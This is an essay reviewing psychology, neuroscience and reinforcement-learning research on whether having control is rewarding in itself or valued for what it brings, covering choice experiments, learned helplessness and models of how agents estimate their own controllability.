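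Control did have some influence. After a forced trial, people returned to the free path less often when swaps were common. Normally they stayed with a picture that had won and were more likely to drop one that had lost, but after a swap they tended to repeat their choice whatever the result. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep control. A simpler explanation may be that people ignored results they had not produced and carried on as before.

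The opposite approach is to let everyone choose and vary the instrumental divergence, or how far the actions differ in their likely outcomes. For two actions with outcome probabilities P₁ and P₂,

divergence = H(average of P₁ and P₂) − average of H(P₁) and H(P₂)

where H is entropy. This equals the mutual information between action and outcome for someone who uses both actions equally often.

Twenty-four students at the University of California, Irvine, played virtual slot machines that gave out tokens in three colours. There were two kinds of machine, and both gave the second colour 30% of the time. The rest of the time, one kind gave the first colour and the other gave the third. Students picked a room with two machines, then played six rounds in it. Each kind of machine has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and an equal mixture of the two has 1.58 bits. A room with one machine of each kind has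 a divergence of 0.70 bits, the difference between these entropies, while a room with two machines of the same kind has none.

Students preferred the mixed room when both rooms paid the same on average. They had no clear preference when the mixed room averaged $1.95 a round and the other $2.30, but they strongly preferred the mixed room when the other averaged $1.60. The money was imaginary, but the experimenters took the results as a sign that students had given up earnings for control.

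The figures do not support this. The $1.95 is the average of one machine worth $2.30 a round and another worth $1.60. A student who played only the better machine could expect $2.30 in the mixed room, the same as in the room with two good machines. The students behaved as they would have if they cared only about money. They showed no preference between those two rooms, but strongly preferred the mixed room to one with two bad machines. The mixed room was a sensible precaution even at equal pay, because the experimenters sometimes changed the value of the tokens after students had committed to a room, and only students with two different machines could adapt. In practice, students earned about the same in both rooms.

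In a second experiment, with another 24 students, a computer played some of the rooms by alternating between the two machines. Students no longer favoured the mixed room when the computer played it, even though it still gave out all three colours, so variety had not drawn them to it. But alternating also removed the chance to stick to the better machine.

The results from Paris and Irvine are compatible. Students in Irvine wanted machines that did different things, and having them could be useful. In Paris, getting one picture rather than the other had no value, and people hardly minded losing control over which picture they got as long as they could still choose.

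### Control, pride and money

In both sets of experiments, people's earnings did not depend on their wins. In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2020) had participants play for real money, winning 20 cents or nothing in each round. In one version of the game, participants picked one of two colours. In another, they searched for the brightest square within a colour. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance, so participants won half the time whatever they did in either version. They still felt they had much more influence when they searched for the brightest square, and they were prouder of winning.

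In the last of three studies, participants then made 96 choices between the two versions, where each version came with a sum of money. The sums changed in response to earlier choices, to find the point where a person was indifferent between the versions. Participants knew they would play some of the rounds they chose and keep the money. The pride they had reported predicted how much they preferred the version with more control, even when it cost them money.

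Both versions involved choosing, so a liking for choice cannot explain the difference. But searching for the brightest square was also a test of skill, and Stolz and colleagues found that pride rose more than happiness when people believed they had earned a win. People may have given up rewards for a chance to succeed at something. Some may have believed they could beat the 50% win rate with more practice, in which case overconfidence would explain their choices better than a love of control.

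### Brain responses to an upcoming choice

If choosing is rewarding, a signal that a choice is coming should activate parts of the brain that respond to reward. Leotti and Delgado tested this prediction in 2011. Volunteers in a brain scanner saw a cue that showed whether they would pick a yellow or a blue card themselves or confirm the computer's pick. The two cards had the same chance of winning, so choosing did not change the expected reward. The cue for a free choice produced more activity in reward regions, including the ventral striatum, than the cue for the computer's pick. In 2014 they reported a similar result when people were trying to avoid losses.

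The 2011 design did not clearly separate anticipating a choice from receiving the reward. Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, added a variable delay before the outcome and tested 122 healthy people with a median age of 62. The yellow card won 80% of the time and the blue card 20%, so that people had something to learn. On forced trials, the computer copied the participant's picks from three trials earlier, which was meant to keep the rewards similar.

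Afterwards, 93% of participants said they preferred the trials on which they chose. The cue for a free choice raised activity in the putamen (part of the striatum), the insula, the cingulate cortex and the right inferior frontal gyrus (part of the prefrontal cortex). Romaniuk and colleagues refer to the ventral striatum in their abstract, but their detailed results place the activity in the putamen. The response in the left putamen was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression, although none of the participants had a diagnosis.

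The striatum is active for many reasons besides reward. Leotti and colleagues mention that parts of it respond to anything that stands out. People also have to prepare when they see the cue for a free choice, because they must remember which card is better and decide, whereas after the other cue they only wait for instructions. Preparation and attention could therefore produce at least some of the difference between the cues. Stolz and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing two tasks that both required a choice. In 39 people, they found more activity in the ventral striatum before the task with more control, but that task was also more demanding.

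Romaniuk and colleagues also ran an analysis closer to what reinforcement learning means by a reward. They treated each cue as a predictor of points, like the tone before the boxes, and used a learning model to estimate how much value it should have gained for each person as the game went on. They then looked for brain activity that followed these values, and found no overall difference between the free-choice and forced-choice cues. The only difference was that in people who described themselves as more autonomous, activity in part of the caudate, another region of the striatum, followed the value of the free-choice cue more strongly. Romaniuk and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too easy to reveal an overall effect, or that their model did not capture what choice adds. Either way, the activity before a choice has not yet been shown to work as a reward in learning.

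Future studies could test whether people with a stronger response to the cue also give up more pay to choose. They also need to separate the components of control. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* lists three: the opportunity to choose, the link between actions and results, and the rate of reward. It leaves open how the prefrontal cortex and the striatum interact to produce the feeling of control.

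Experiments that interfere with the prefrontal cortex provide stronger evidence about its role. Leotti and colleagues describe work by Maier and others on rats that could stop an electric shock. When the researchers inactivated the medial prefrontal cortex, the rats reacted as if they could not stop the shock. When they stimulated it in rats that could not stop the shock, those rats showed less stress. The region evidently matters for the calming effect of control. But control could calm a rat under threat without being rewarding when there is no threat.

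### When people do without choice

People do not want to make every decision themselves. Leotti and colleagues cite a healthcare survey in which 95.6% of 823 participants said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same of making them. Patients may lack the knowledge to choose well, and they may also fear being blamed for a bad result. The survey suggests that people can value their options highly without enjoying choosing, at least when a mistake could be more serious than in the Paris game, where a wrong pick cost one euro sign.

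Choice may also do little for people when a task takes effort. In *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* (Sullivan-Toole, Richey and Tricomi, 2017), students at Rutgers University shot aliens with "blasters" that they charged by tapping a key quickly. Easy blasters needed 11 to 20 taps and hard ones 21 to 30. On some trials, students chose between two blasters of the same kind, so the choice looked meaningful but could not save them any work.

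This illusion of control had no benefit. In a game with only easy blasters, 34 students succeeded on 94.2% of trials with a choice and 95.0% without one, and their liking for the two sets of blasters changed by the same amount. Another 33 students also showed no benefit when they used both easy and hard blasters but could never choose between the two kinds.

In the last experiment, another 33 students sometimes had a real choice between an easy and a hard blaster. They also did slightly better when they chose between two hard blasters (95.5%) than when they were given one (93.6%). Sullivan-Toole and colleagues suggest that occasional real control made the empty choices motivating as well. The evidence is thin, because the effect of choice appeared only when the researchers left out the trials with a real choice, and an analysis of all the trials found no significant differences. Choice did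 not affect how much the students liked the blasters in any of the experiments. But the students rated individual blasters and never had to say whether they would rather have a choice, so these experiments are better evidence about effort than about the preference for choosing.

*Intrinsic and extrinsic control impact motivation and outcome sensitivity* (Mehta, Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that may look like evidence against a drive for control. The study compared two ways of deciding how hard to work. Under what the paper calls extrinsic control, the participant receives an offer, such as 40 key presses for a dollar, and accepts or rejects it. Under intrinsic control, the participant sees only the dollar and decides how many presses to do for it. The rewards are extrinsic in both cases, so "control" here means only who sets the amount of effort.

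Participants were more willing to work when the effort was set for them than when they set it themselves, both among 181 people tested in person, some of whom had depression or an anxiety disorder, and among 258 people tested online. When the effort was set for them, people with depression were less willing than healthy participants to accept offers, and people with anxiety were more willing. The groups differed little when they set the effort themselves.

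So setting their own terms did not make people work harder, but that does not necessarily mean they disliked it. Someone who would accept 40 presses for a dollar might offer only 20 if asked to name a number, just as a shopper who would pay $10 for a coffee might suggest $5. Mehta and colleagues also gave every participant both kinds of trial without letting them choose, so we cannot tell which kind they preferred.

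## Is control valued for itself or for what it has brought?

Most people in the Paris experiments behaved as if free choice carried a bonus reward. Natural selection may have built that bonus into the human reward function, or each person may have learned it because acting for themselves has usually led to better outcomes.

One argument that selection made control rewarding in itself is that learning within a single lifetime can hardly explain its value. A young animal that practises handling things may not need the skill until it is grown, and a prediction error can hardly credit practice from years before. Selection can favour such practice because it acts on the results of whole lives. Another argument draws on research into exploration. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why most psychologists stopped treating exploration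 as a by-product of hunger and thirst. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploring can have led to food or comfort often enough to acquire their value. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals without further pairing with food, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses its effect. If exploration is a primary reward, control could be one too, although this is an argument by analogy.

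The argument for learning is that no other cue has been followed by reward as often as control. A child's own actions bring rewards every day for years, whereas a laboratory tone may precede food only a few hundred times. *On the origin of the reward function* describes two steps by which a cue becomes rewarding. The cue first gains a stored value from being paired with reward. Later, when the animal makes a decision, that stored value enters the reward function alongside food and other rewards. Someone who had learned to value control in this way would want it even with no further benefit in mind. The preference could also last long after control stopped bringing rewards, because animals give up a habit more slowly if it has been rewarded only some of the time, as control is.

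### How learning can overrate a free choice

In the simplest version of the learning account, people value control because choosing for themselves has in fact brought better results. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, propose that people would come to overvalue what they choose even if choosing had not brought better results.

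The researchers started with credit assignment, a problem that any brain must solve if it learns from reward. When something good happens, the brain should strengthen the connections that produced the successful action and leave the others alone. But dopamine, the chemical that carries the learning signal, spreads widely through the striatum. Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, described their solution. Signals in the striatum represent how good each available action is. When the signal for one action is strong enough, a region called the substantia nigra pars reticulata stops inhibiting the movement. In the model, it also stops inhibiting the cells that supply the dopamine. If an unexpected reward follows, those cells respond more strongly than they would have if the person had not selected the action, so the brain learns most from rewards that follow its own choices.

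An example with two learning rates shows the side effect. Suppose the rate is usually 0.1 but rises to 0.2 for positive errors after a free choice. A person freely chooses picture A and is made to take picture B. Both pictures start with a value of 0, and each brings one win (worth 1) and then one loss (worth 0).

- Picture A rises to 0.2 after the win. The loss gives an error of −0.2, which counts at the usual rate, so the value falls to 0.18.
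- Picture B rises to 0.1 after the win and falls to 0.09 after the loss.

The pictures have identical records, but A is now worth twice as much. With more experience the gap narrows without closing. If a picture wins with probability p, the value v of a freely chosen one settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

p × 0.2 × (1 − v) = (1 − p) × 0.1 × v

For a picture that wins 80% of the time, v is 0.89, while the value of the forced picture settles at 0.80, which is correct. This person will look forward to situations with a free choice, even though choosing never earned them anything extra and the model contains no reward for control.

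Cockburn and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people, who learned about Japanese characters that won or lost points with different probabilities. Participants chose freely among six characters. For another six, the computer marked the one they had to take. The forced trials copied each participant's free choices and their results, so every freely chosen character had a matching forced one with the same history. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, consider this better than earlier designs, which compared an option people had chosen with one they had rejected. In those designs, the chosen option may have been the better of the two, because people may work out what an option is worth only when they have to choose.

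When participants later had to pick between twins, they preferred the one they had chosen freely for the three characters that won more often than they lost, but had no preference for the three that lost more often. A fixed bonus for every free choice should have produced a preference among the losing characters too, so this result counts against a reward for choosing itself. It is weaker evidence against a reward for control, because Robert White's feeling of efficacy comes from achieving what one intended, and a pick that loses a point is a failure. A primary reward for *successful* action would produce much the same pattern as amplified errors.

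The two-rate example doesn't fit the losing characters either. At a 20% chance of winning, it gives the chosen picture a value of 0.33 against 0.20. People seldom keep choosing a picture that usually loses, so there would be few wins to amplify. The model that Cockburn and colleagues used is also more complex than the example. It has a "go" pathway that promotes an action and a "no-go" pathway that holds it back, and it predicted a bias only for rewarding options.

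They also used saliva samples to test for variants of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine's reinforcing effect. In people with one variant, the preference for the freely chosen twin was greatest for characters that won 80% of the time and shrank as the odds got worse. In the others, it was greatest at 60% and shrank as the odds improved. The model reproduced both patterns when the researchers changed the balance between the two pathways. These results link the preference to reward learning in the striatum but do not identify the mechanism, because, as Niv and colleagues point out, the two groups probably did not differ in how much free choice amplified their learning.

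Niv and colleagues suggest, more simply, that people pay more attention when they have to earn a reward by choosing well than when they follow instructions. They also consider the possibility that how good an option seems fluctuates randomly, and that people tend to pick it when it seems better than usual. In that case the bias would be largest for options with a low initial value, but the data showed the opposite.

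Other experiments had results similar to Cockburn's. In two experiments from *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, a reward had a greater effect on which task people chose next if they had chosen the rewarded task themselves. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found that people learned more from good surprises than bad ones about the option they chose, and more from bad surprises than good ones about the option they rejected. So people may learn more from whatever confirms that they chose well, which is different from a preference for control. The people with the strongest bias were also slower to adapt when the better option became the worse one.

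Amplified errors cannot fully explain the preference for free choice, though. If a picture always wins, its value climbs to 1 at either learning rate, leaving no errors to amplify. Yet the Paris participants still preferred the free path when the forced picture always won, and *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* could explain their choices only with its fixed bonus.

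### What a search for the best reward function finds

The evolutionary position needs an explanation of why selection would reward anything besides food, safety and mating. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2010, approached this as a search problem. Imagine a designer who wants a population of learning agents to do well by some outer measure of fitness, such as the number of meals each one eats in its life. The designer cannot tell the agents what to do, and can only choose the reward function they are born with. Each agent then learns in whatever environment it lands in. The best reward function is

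r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the whole history of an agent that learns with reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and over chance.

The obvious choice is to reward fitness itself, with a point for each meal. The best reward function in the search can't do worse than this one, because the search includes it. It can do better when it compensates for the limits of real learners, which die young or misunderstand their surroundings. An ideal learner with unlimited time in an unchanging world would need only the point per meal.

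In one experiment, the agent moved around a six-by-six grid with barriers and two boxes, placed in corners that varied between environments. A closed box always held food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food was gone if the agent did not eat it during the next step. Open boxes closed again at random, after ten steps on average. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

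The winning function gave a large reward for having just eaten. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, and a small penalty in its other hungry states. Opening a box is not eating, so the function rewarded something besides eating. Agents with this function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best reward based on eating alone mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

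In a harsher version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, here by making a half-open box less unpleasant than the other hungry states. Agents spent the foodless half of their lives playing with the boxes and learning the way between them, so they could feed as soon as food appeared. Play was useful only up to a point. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

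The other experiment used three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. Once the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could not see it without going there. The agent planned ahead using a model of its world, but the model wrongly assumed that what it could see at the moment was all that mattered. The candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for doing something it had not done lately:

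novelty payment = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation. Repeating an action immediately gives no reward, and repeating it after ten steps gives a reward of 0.9.

Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. They got stuck because they kept expecting food where they had found it before. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5. Agents with the best combination of rewards ate 408.7, and that combination weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

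Barto, one of the paper's four authors, uses these results to support a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards rather than a sharp line. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it, and selection can attach a reward to either. This supports the claim that a reward for control *could* be primary, but it is weaker support for the claim that evolution produced one. The search in the box world could find a reward for half-open boxes because the researchers had included the state of the boxes in the candidate reward functions. No candidate rewarded control in general, so the search could not have found such a reward. The function it found also rewards a half-open box no matter who opened it, though this makes no difference where only the agent opens boxes. The corridor agents came to prefer variety, which is one of the rival explanations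 for behaviour that looks like a drive for control.

In this framework, an artificial agent that discovers during its own life that control leads to reward has learned a value, which will fall when control stops leading to reward. Control can become a reward in itself only through the outer search. A designer could add a measure such as empowerment to the possible ingredients of the reward function and let performance across many environments set its weight, which might be zero. A shaping reward is a halfway option, equivalent to giving the agent optimistic starting values. It speeds up early learning, and then its effect fades. In the box world with the late food, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

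### How early do babies enjoy having an effect?

Babies have had the least time to learn to value control, so they offer the best chance of seeing an inborn liking for it. In 1969, Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee tied a ribbon from the ankles of babies aged nine to twelve weeks to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking shook the mobile. The babies soon kicked much more. Babies who saw the mobile move regardless of their kicks did not, so the increase was not just excitement at the sight of it. But the babies may have kicked because they liked seeing the mobile move, as a hungry rat presses a lever to get food, rather than because they liked controlling it.

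John Watson and Craig Ramey came closer to isolating control in 1972. They gave eight-week-olds a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. For some babies, the mobile turned when they pressed their heads on a pillow containing a sensor. For others, it turned regardless of what they did, or hung still. Only the babies who controlled the mobile became more active on the pillow, and their mothers reported that after a few days the babies smiled and cooed at it. Movement alone does not explain the smiles, because the babies whose mobile turned independently also saw it move. The mothers were not neutral observers, but this is about as close as the early studies get to showing that babies enjoy the control and not just the movement.

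Later work has questioned how much babies understand about their own influence. In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues built a simulated "babybot" with no representation of cause and effect, and it still moved the connected limb more. More kicking is therefore not enough to show that a baby senses its influence. However, the babybot did not reproduce the further burst of movement that babies show when the connection stops working. That burst suggests that babies notice the loss of control, as does the distress of the four-month-olds who lost control of a reward that kept coming. In 2023, Aliza Sloan, Nancy Jones and Scott Kelso tracked the movements of babies aged three to four months with a tethered mobile. They described abrupt changes in some babies' movements, which they took to be the moment of discovery. But a baby could notice that it has an effect without finding that rewarding.

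None of these babies is young enough to rule out learning. By eight weeks, a baby has cried and been fed hundreds of times. Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed in 1980 that babies less than three days old would change the timing of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother's voice instead of another woman's. A newborn that can learn that connection so quickly can learn a lot in two months about the benefits of acting. The infant studies therefore make a very slow learning process unlikely, but not a fast one.

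### One general drive or many specific ones

If evolution did build something in, it could be a single drive for control that covers everything from moving an arm to winning an argument, or several narrow drives that happen to make an animal more capable. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the brain and artificial intelligence, have debated this at length.

Cannell, who has also proposed human empowerment as an aim for AI, holds that two general signals account for most of an infant's decisions. These are the value of information, which amounts to curiosity, and empowerment, in the loose sense of having many options. On his view, a baby first tries to control its own flailing limbs. It then discovers that its parents' thoughts and moods affect what happens to it, tries to influence those, and so comes to care about social status. Death removes every option, so he sees no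 need for a separate drive to explain the fear of it. He illustrates play with his dog and cat, whose favourite game is a chase that ends with the dog pinning the cat down. A pinned cat has few options, so its planning system marks that state, and whatever leads to it, as bad. When the cat later sees the dog across a room, it runs for the middle, partly because it can jump from there onto either the table or the couch.

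Byrnes thinks the reward function contains many specific drives, enough to fill thousands of lines of code, and that learning and planning account for the rest. People want money because it has bought them things, and they avoid prison because they can work out what it would be like. Neither requires a drive for empowerment. He accepts that a fear of heights helps preserve an animal's options, but the fear also helps the animal survive and reproduce, and he doesn't see what empowerment adds to that explanation.

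Byrnes's main objection is that a young animal cannot calculate what will empower it. An adult deciding whether to carry lock picks needs to know where they will be that afternoon, and a newborn knows far less about its future than the adult does about the afternoon. Baby bats constantly flap their arms and human babies do not, although flapping achieves nothing for either at that age. Byrnes infers that bats have an inborn urge to flap, just as babies have inborn urges to grasp, stand and walk. Cannell replies that the animal needs no foresight, because an agent that maximises its options from moment to moment will discover what its body can do, and a bat's long arms are suited to flapping. Simulated agents have learned to balance and walk in this way.

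Those simulations show that a general drive could be enough, but not whether animals have one. Newborn humans make stepping movements long before they can walk, which Byrnes takes as a sign of more specific mechanisms. His bat example is weaker evidence than it seems, because he assumed without checking that bats would flap even if they grew up away from other bats.

Play is harder for Cannell to explain. His account explains why a cat being chased tries not to be caught, but not why two animals with nothing at stake start chasing each other when they could rest. Byrnes thinks the purpose of play-fighting is practice for real fights, and a kitten that has never seen a real fight has no way to learn that. He also points out that rats without a cortex still play, which suggests that older parts of the brain drive play. Cannell replies that rats rely on the cortex much less than humans do, so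 the result may not apply to humans.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than this suggests. Byrnes accepts that people learn many kinds of behaviour that increase their options, and Cannell accepts that sexual desire does not come from empowerment. Cannell also grants that genes could set how much weight a person gives to curiosity and to control, so a general drive could vary between families. But a pure empowerment drive, unlike specific drives, would make people want a button that gave them a hundred new ways to be tortured, because it would add a hundred options. Hardly anyone would want that button. People seem to want control over things they already care about, which fits control being either a learned value or a general drive that is weak compared with fear and pain.

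The box world resembles Byrnes's picture because the reward that emerged there was for opening boxes, not for having options. No other result was possible there, so the resemblance is little evidence about brains. On Byrnes's view, some particular kinds of control, such as grasping an object, would be primary rewards from birth, while the adult's general wish to be in charge would be mostly learned.

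### Observations that would separate the positions

The obvious test is whether an animal's preference for control fades once control stops bringing other rewards. If the preference persisted for a very long time, that would be good evidence that control is a primary reward. Fading would not show that the animal had learned the preference, because inborn optimism about control, like a shaping reward, would also fade.

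Changing the early experience itself would be more informative. Experimenters could raise one group of animals in cages where pressing levers and moving objects brought food, and another where the same food arrived at the same times whatever the animals did. If both groups later gave something up to keep a choice that brought them nothing, the second group could not have learned its preference from food. A third group could grow up in cages where waiting brought more food than acting. If the preference for control is learned, these animals should prefer to leave things alone, but if control is a primary reward, they should still favor it when the returns are equal. The test would still be imperfect, since no animal can grow up without learning to control its own body.

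In people, a test with certain outcomes could show whether successful choice carries a bonus reward or choice amplifies learning. Participants would learn about new pictures that always win, with free and forced twins as in Cockburn's experiment, until they made no prediction errors. If choice amplifies those errors, the preference for the free twin should disappear, whereas if successful choice carries its own reward, the preference should remain. This test would not show where such a reward came from, so the rearing experiment is also needed.

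Researchers could test the disagreement between Cannell and Byrnes by giving babies an ability that evolution never prepared them for, such as working a small mechanical gripper with their feet. If control in general is rewarding, a baby should practise with the gripper about as eagerly as it practises grasping by hand, once it discovers that the gripper responds. Byrnes expects babies to learn to use such a device eventually, through curiosity and lucky accidents, but without the early urge they have to grasp and stand.

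## How do people judge how much control they have?

A brain or a program must estimate how much control it has before it can compute a reward for control. A baby, for example, cannot enjoy working a gripper with its feet until it notices that the gripper responds to them. But the estimate is useful even without such a reward. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) gives the example of a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More time on court will help if the cause is too little practice, but not if it is the wind, so even a player who cares only about winning has to work out which it is. So when people act differently because they have more control, the estimate alone may explain the change.

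### Why a pessimist does not find out

In 2009, Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan proposed an account of how beliefs about control could guide exploration. In their account, an agent uses its experience of earlier situations to form a prior belief about how controllable such situations tend to be. When it enters a new situation, it updates this belief with new evidence by Bayes' rule and uses the result to decide whether exploring is worthwhile.

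A made-up example shows how much the prior belief matters. Two machines look the same, and each has five buttons. A press takes 4 points of effort, and a pellet is worth 10 points. On the responsive machine, one button always delivers a pellet and the other four never do. On the random machine, any press has a 20% chance of delivering a pellet. The first press therefore has a 20% chance of success on either machine.

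Suppose the first press brings a pellet. An optimist who was 90% sure that the machine was responsive now thinks the same button will bring another pellet with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%. A pessimist who thought this only 10% likely puts the probability at 28%. The pellet changed neither person's belief about the machine, because it was equally likely on both machines.

The pessimist may never press. The first press uses 4 points and returns 2 on average, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a button that always works makes up for the 2-point loss. That button would earn 6 points a press, or 60 over ten more presses. The optimist puts the chance of finding it at 18%, which is worth 10.8 points, and presses. The pessimist puts it at 2%, which is worth only 1.2 points, so the pessimist doesn't press and misses any evidence that the machine was responsive.

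Both agents want the same pellets, and neither gets anything for being in control. The difference in their behaviour comes entirely from their beliefs.

### Learned helplessness

Huys and Dayan applied their account to learned helplessness, which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier had demonstrated in dogs in 1967. Some dogs could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each had a partner that received the same shocks but could not stop them. The experimenters then moved the dogs to a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks soon learned to jump. Most of their partners didn't, and endured the shocks.

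Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In Bayesian terms, repeated shocks they could not stop had given them a strong prior that their actions had no effect. This would explain why a helpless dog sometimes jumped the barrier, escaped, and then went back to taking the shocks, since a dog with that prior would attribute one success to luck. It would also explain why dogs that had first learned to stop shocks did not become helpless when they later received shocks they could not stop.

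In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. They argued that passivity is an animal's unlearned reaction to prolonged pain or threat, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The passivity depends on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region of the brainstem that supplies serotonin. The medial prefrontal cortex detects control and inhibits the dorsal raphe. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) compares this connection to a brake. The revision fits results from Maier's rats, which lost the calming effect of control when researchers inactivated their medial prefrontal cortex.

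The Bayesian account can explain much of this. Default passivity could be a pessimistic prior about control that evolved for prolonged threats, and experience of control would make it less pessimistic. But the two accounts differ on what inescapable shocks do. If helplessness is learned, the shocks make an animal more pessimistic, whereas on the revised view they trigger an unlearned reaction. The revision covers only prolonged bad events, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that babies eagerly kicked to move a mobile.

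Neither version needs a reward for control. An animal has reason enough to act if it expects that acting will stop the shock.

### Predicting with and without one's own actions

Bayes' rule determines what an agent should believe, but the agent still needs a practical way to update its estimate. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, propose that people predict each event in two ways. A "spectator" model uses only the current state of the surroundings, while an "actor" model also uses the person's own action. A driver needs the actor model to predict where the car will go, but a passenger can use the spectator model because their own actions don't steer the car.

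If the actor model predicts better, the person has some control. The size of the advantage is a quantity called transfer entropy:

transfer entropy = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, A)

Here S is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. This is the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the present state. Under this measure, a man who opens his umbrella whenever clouds gather has no control over the rain. The clouds are part of the present state, so the spectator model already predicts the rain, and knowing that he opened his umbrella doesn't improve the prediction.

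People are unlikely to compute entropies, so Ligneul and colleagues' model uses a running approximation. After each event, it takes the probability that the actor model assigned to what happened and subtracts the probability that the spectator model assigned. Suppose a blue button brings up a square 90% of the time, and two other buttons usually bring up other shapes. When the person presses the blue button and a square appears, the actor model assigns it 0.9 and the spectator model about 0.33, so the difference is 0.57. If squares follow circles 90% of the time whatever the person presses, both models assign 0.9 and the difference is zero. The estimate of control moves part of the way toward each new difference. When the estimate passes a threshold, the person shifts from the spectator model to the actor model.

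The researchers tested this with three shapes and three coloured buttons. A hidden rule made the next shape depend either on the button pressed or only on the previous shape, and the rule changed without warning. Participants sometimes predicted which shape a button would bring up, and which shape a different button would have brought up instead. Those who gave two different answers presumably thought the buttons mattered. Among 50 people, the model with both predictors matched these judgments 72.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a standard model that tracked only what followed each action. The difference is modest, but the model with both predictors also fitted better in two further experiments.

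The task offered no rewards or punishments, so people can estimate control without learning from either, though the instructions did ask them to predict accurately. The design also separated control from predictability, which had varied together in earlier experiments.

This way of estimating control can fail when an agent's actions don't vary. Ligneul and colleagues simulated an agent that used its control to stay in one preferred state forever. Its transfer entropy was zero because, without variety in its actions, the actor model had no advantage. An agent that stays in a state it prefers can therefore lose track of its control, much as a pessimist who never presses a button can.

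In a scanner, 32 people did the same task. The medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, responded when the actor model's prediction failed but not when the spectator model's did. The striatum evidently responds to information about control even when there is nothing to win, which complicates the interpretation of brain scans in which the cue for a free choice activated it. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also fell when an event suggested that the person had control, whereas it should have risen if control is rewarding. I would not put much weight on this decrease, however, because the result did not remain significant under every statistical correction, and people may place very little value on control over coloured shapes.

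Oxford University's *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control* (2026) describes a study that combined brain imaging with brain stimulation to find out how people distinguish the effects of their own actions from circumstances beyond their control. Stimulation helps because imaging alone cannot show whether a brain region contributes to the judgment or only responds to it.

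Ligneul and colleagues also gave 54 people electric shocks before the task, which only some of them could control. Those with inescapable shocks then estimated less control over the shapes and relied more on the spectator model, to an extent that depended on their anxiety. Helplessness in people can therefore include a changed estimate of control, even in a task without shocks. But because both groups received shocks, the comparison cannot show whether inescapable shocks lowered the estimate or controllable ones raised it, the question on which Maier and Seligman changed their minds.

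### Reflexes and chosen responses

An animal's estimate of its control can also affect which kind of response it makes. Pavlovian responses are inborn reactions to cues, such as approaching a sign of food or freezing at a sign of danger. Instrumental responses are actions an animal chooses because of their past results. The two conflict when, for example, a person has to hold still to get a reward.

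In *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (2019), Dorfman and Gershman proposed that the brain favours whichever of two learning systems better predicts reward. The Pavlovian system learns only how much reward to expect after each cue, while the instrumental system learns how much to expect from each action after each cue. This extra detail helps only if actions affect reward. Suppose a cue leads to reward half the time whether or not a person presses a button. After pressing ten times and waiting ten times, the person may have won on six presses and four waits, so the instrumental system will wrongly predict 60% for pressing and 40% for waiting. The Pavlovian system pools all twenty trials and correctly predicts 50%. If pressing instead wins 80% of the time and waiting 20%, the pooled figure is wrong for both actions and the instrumental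 system predicts better.

This resembles Ligneul's comparison of actor and spectator, applied to rewards instead of events. As Dorfman and Gershman expected, people were more biased toward acting on promising cues when they had little control over the reward. On this account, a helpless animal freezes because its reflexes have taken over. It can recover without any liking for control, as long as it gets evidence that its actions make a difference.

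*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a similar proposal by Mahajan and colleagues, in which uncertainty sets the balance between Pavlovian reflexes and chosen actions. Large recent prediction errors strengthen the Pavlovian fear system, so the animal withdraws, and chosen actions take over as it learns what to expect. Uncertainty and lack of control often go together, but a prisoner whose guards search the cell at the same minute every day has no control and little uncertainty. The prisoner would be left to reflexes if control set the balance, but not if uncertainty did. An experiment that varied the two separately, as Ligneul's did, could show which signal people use.

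### Neural networks that estimate their own control

Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield gave people and artificial neural networks the same task, in which the amount of control changed. They described the work in a preprint, *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, and published it in *PNAS* in March 2026.

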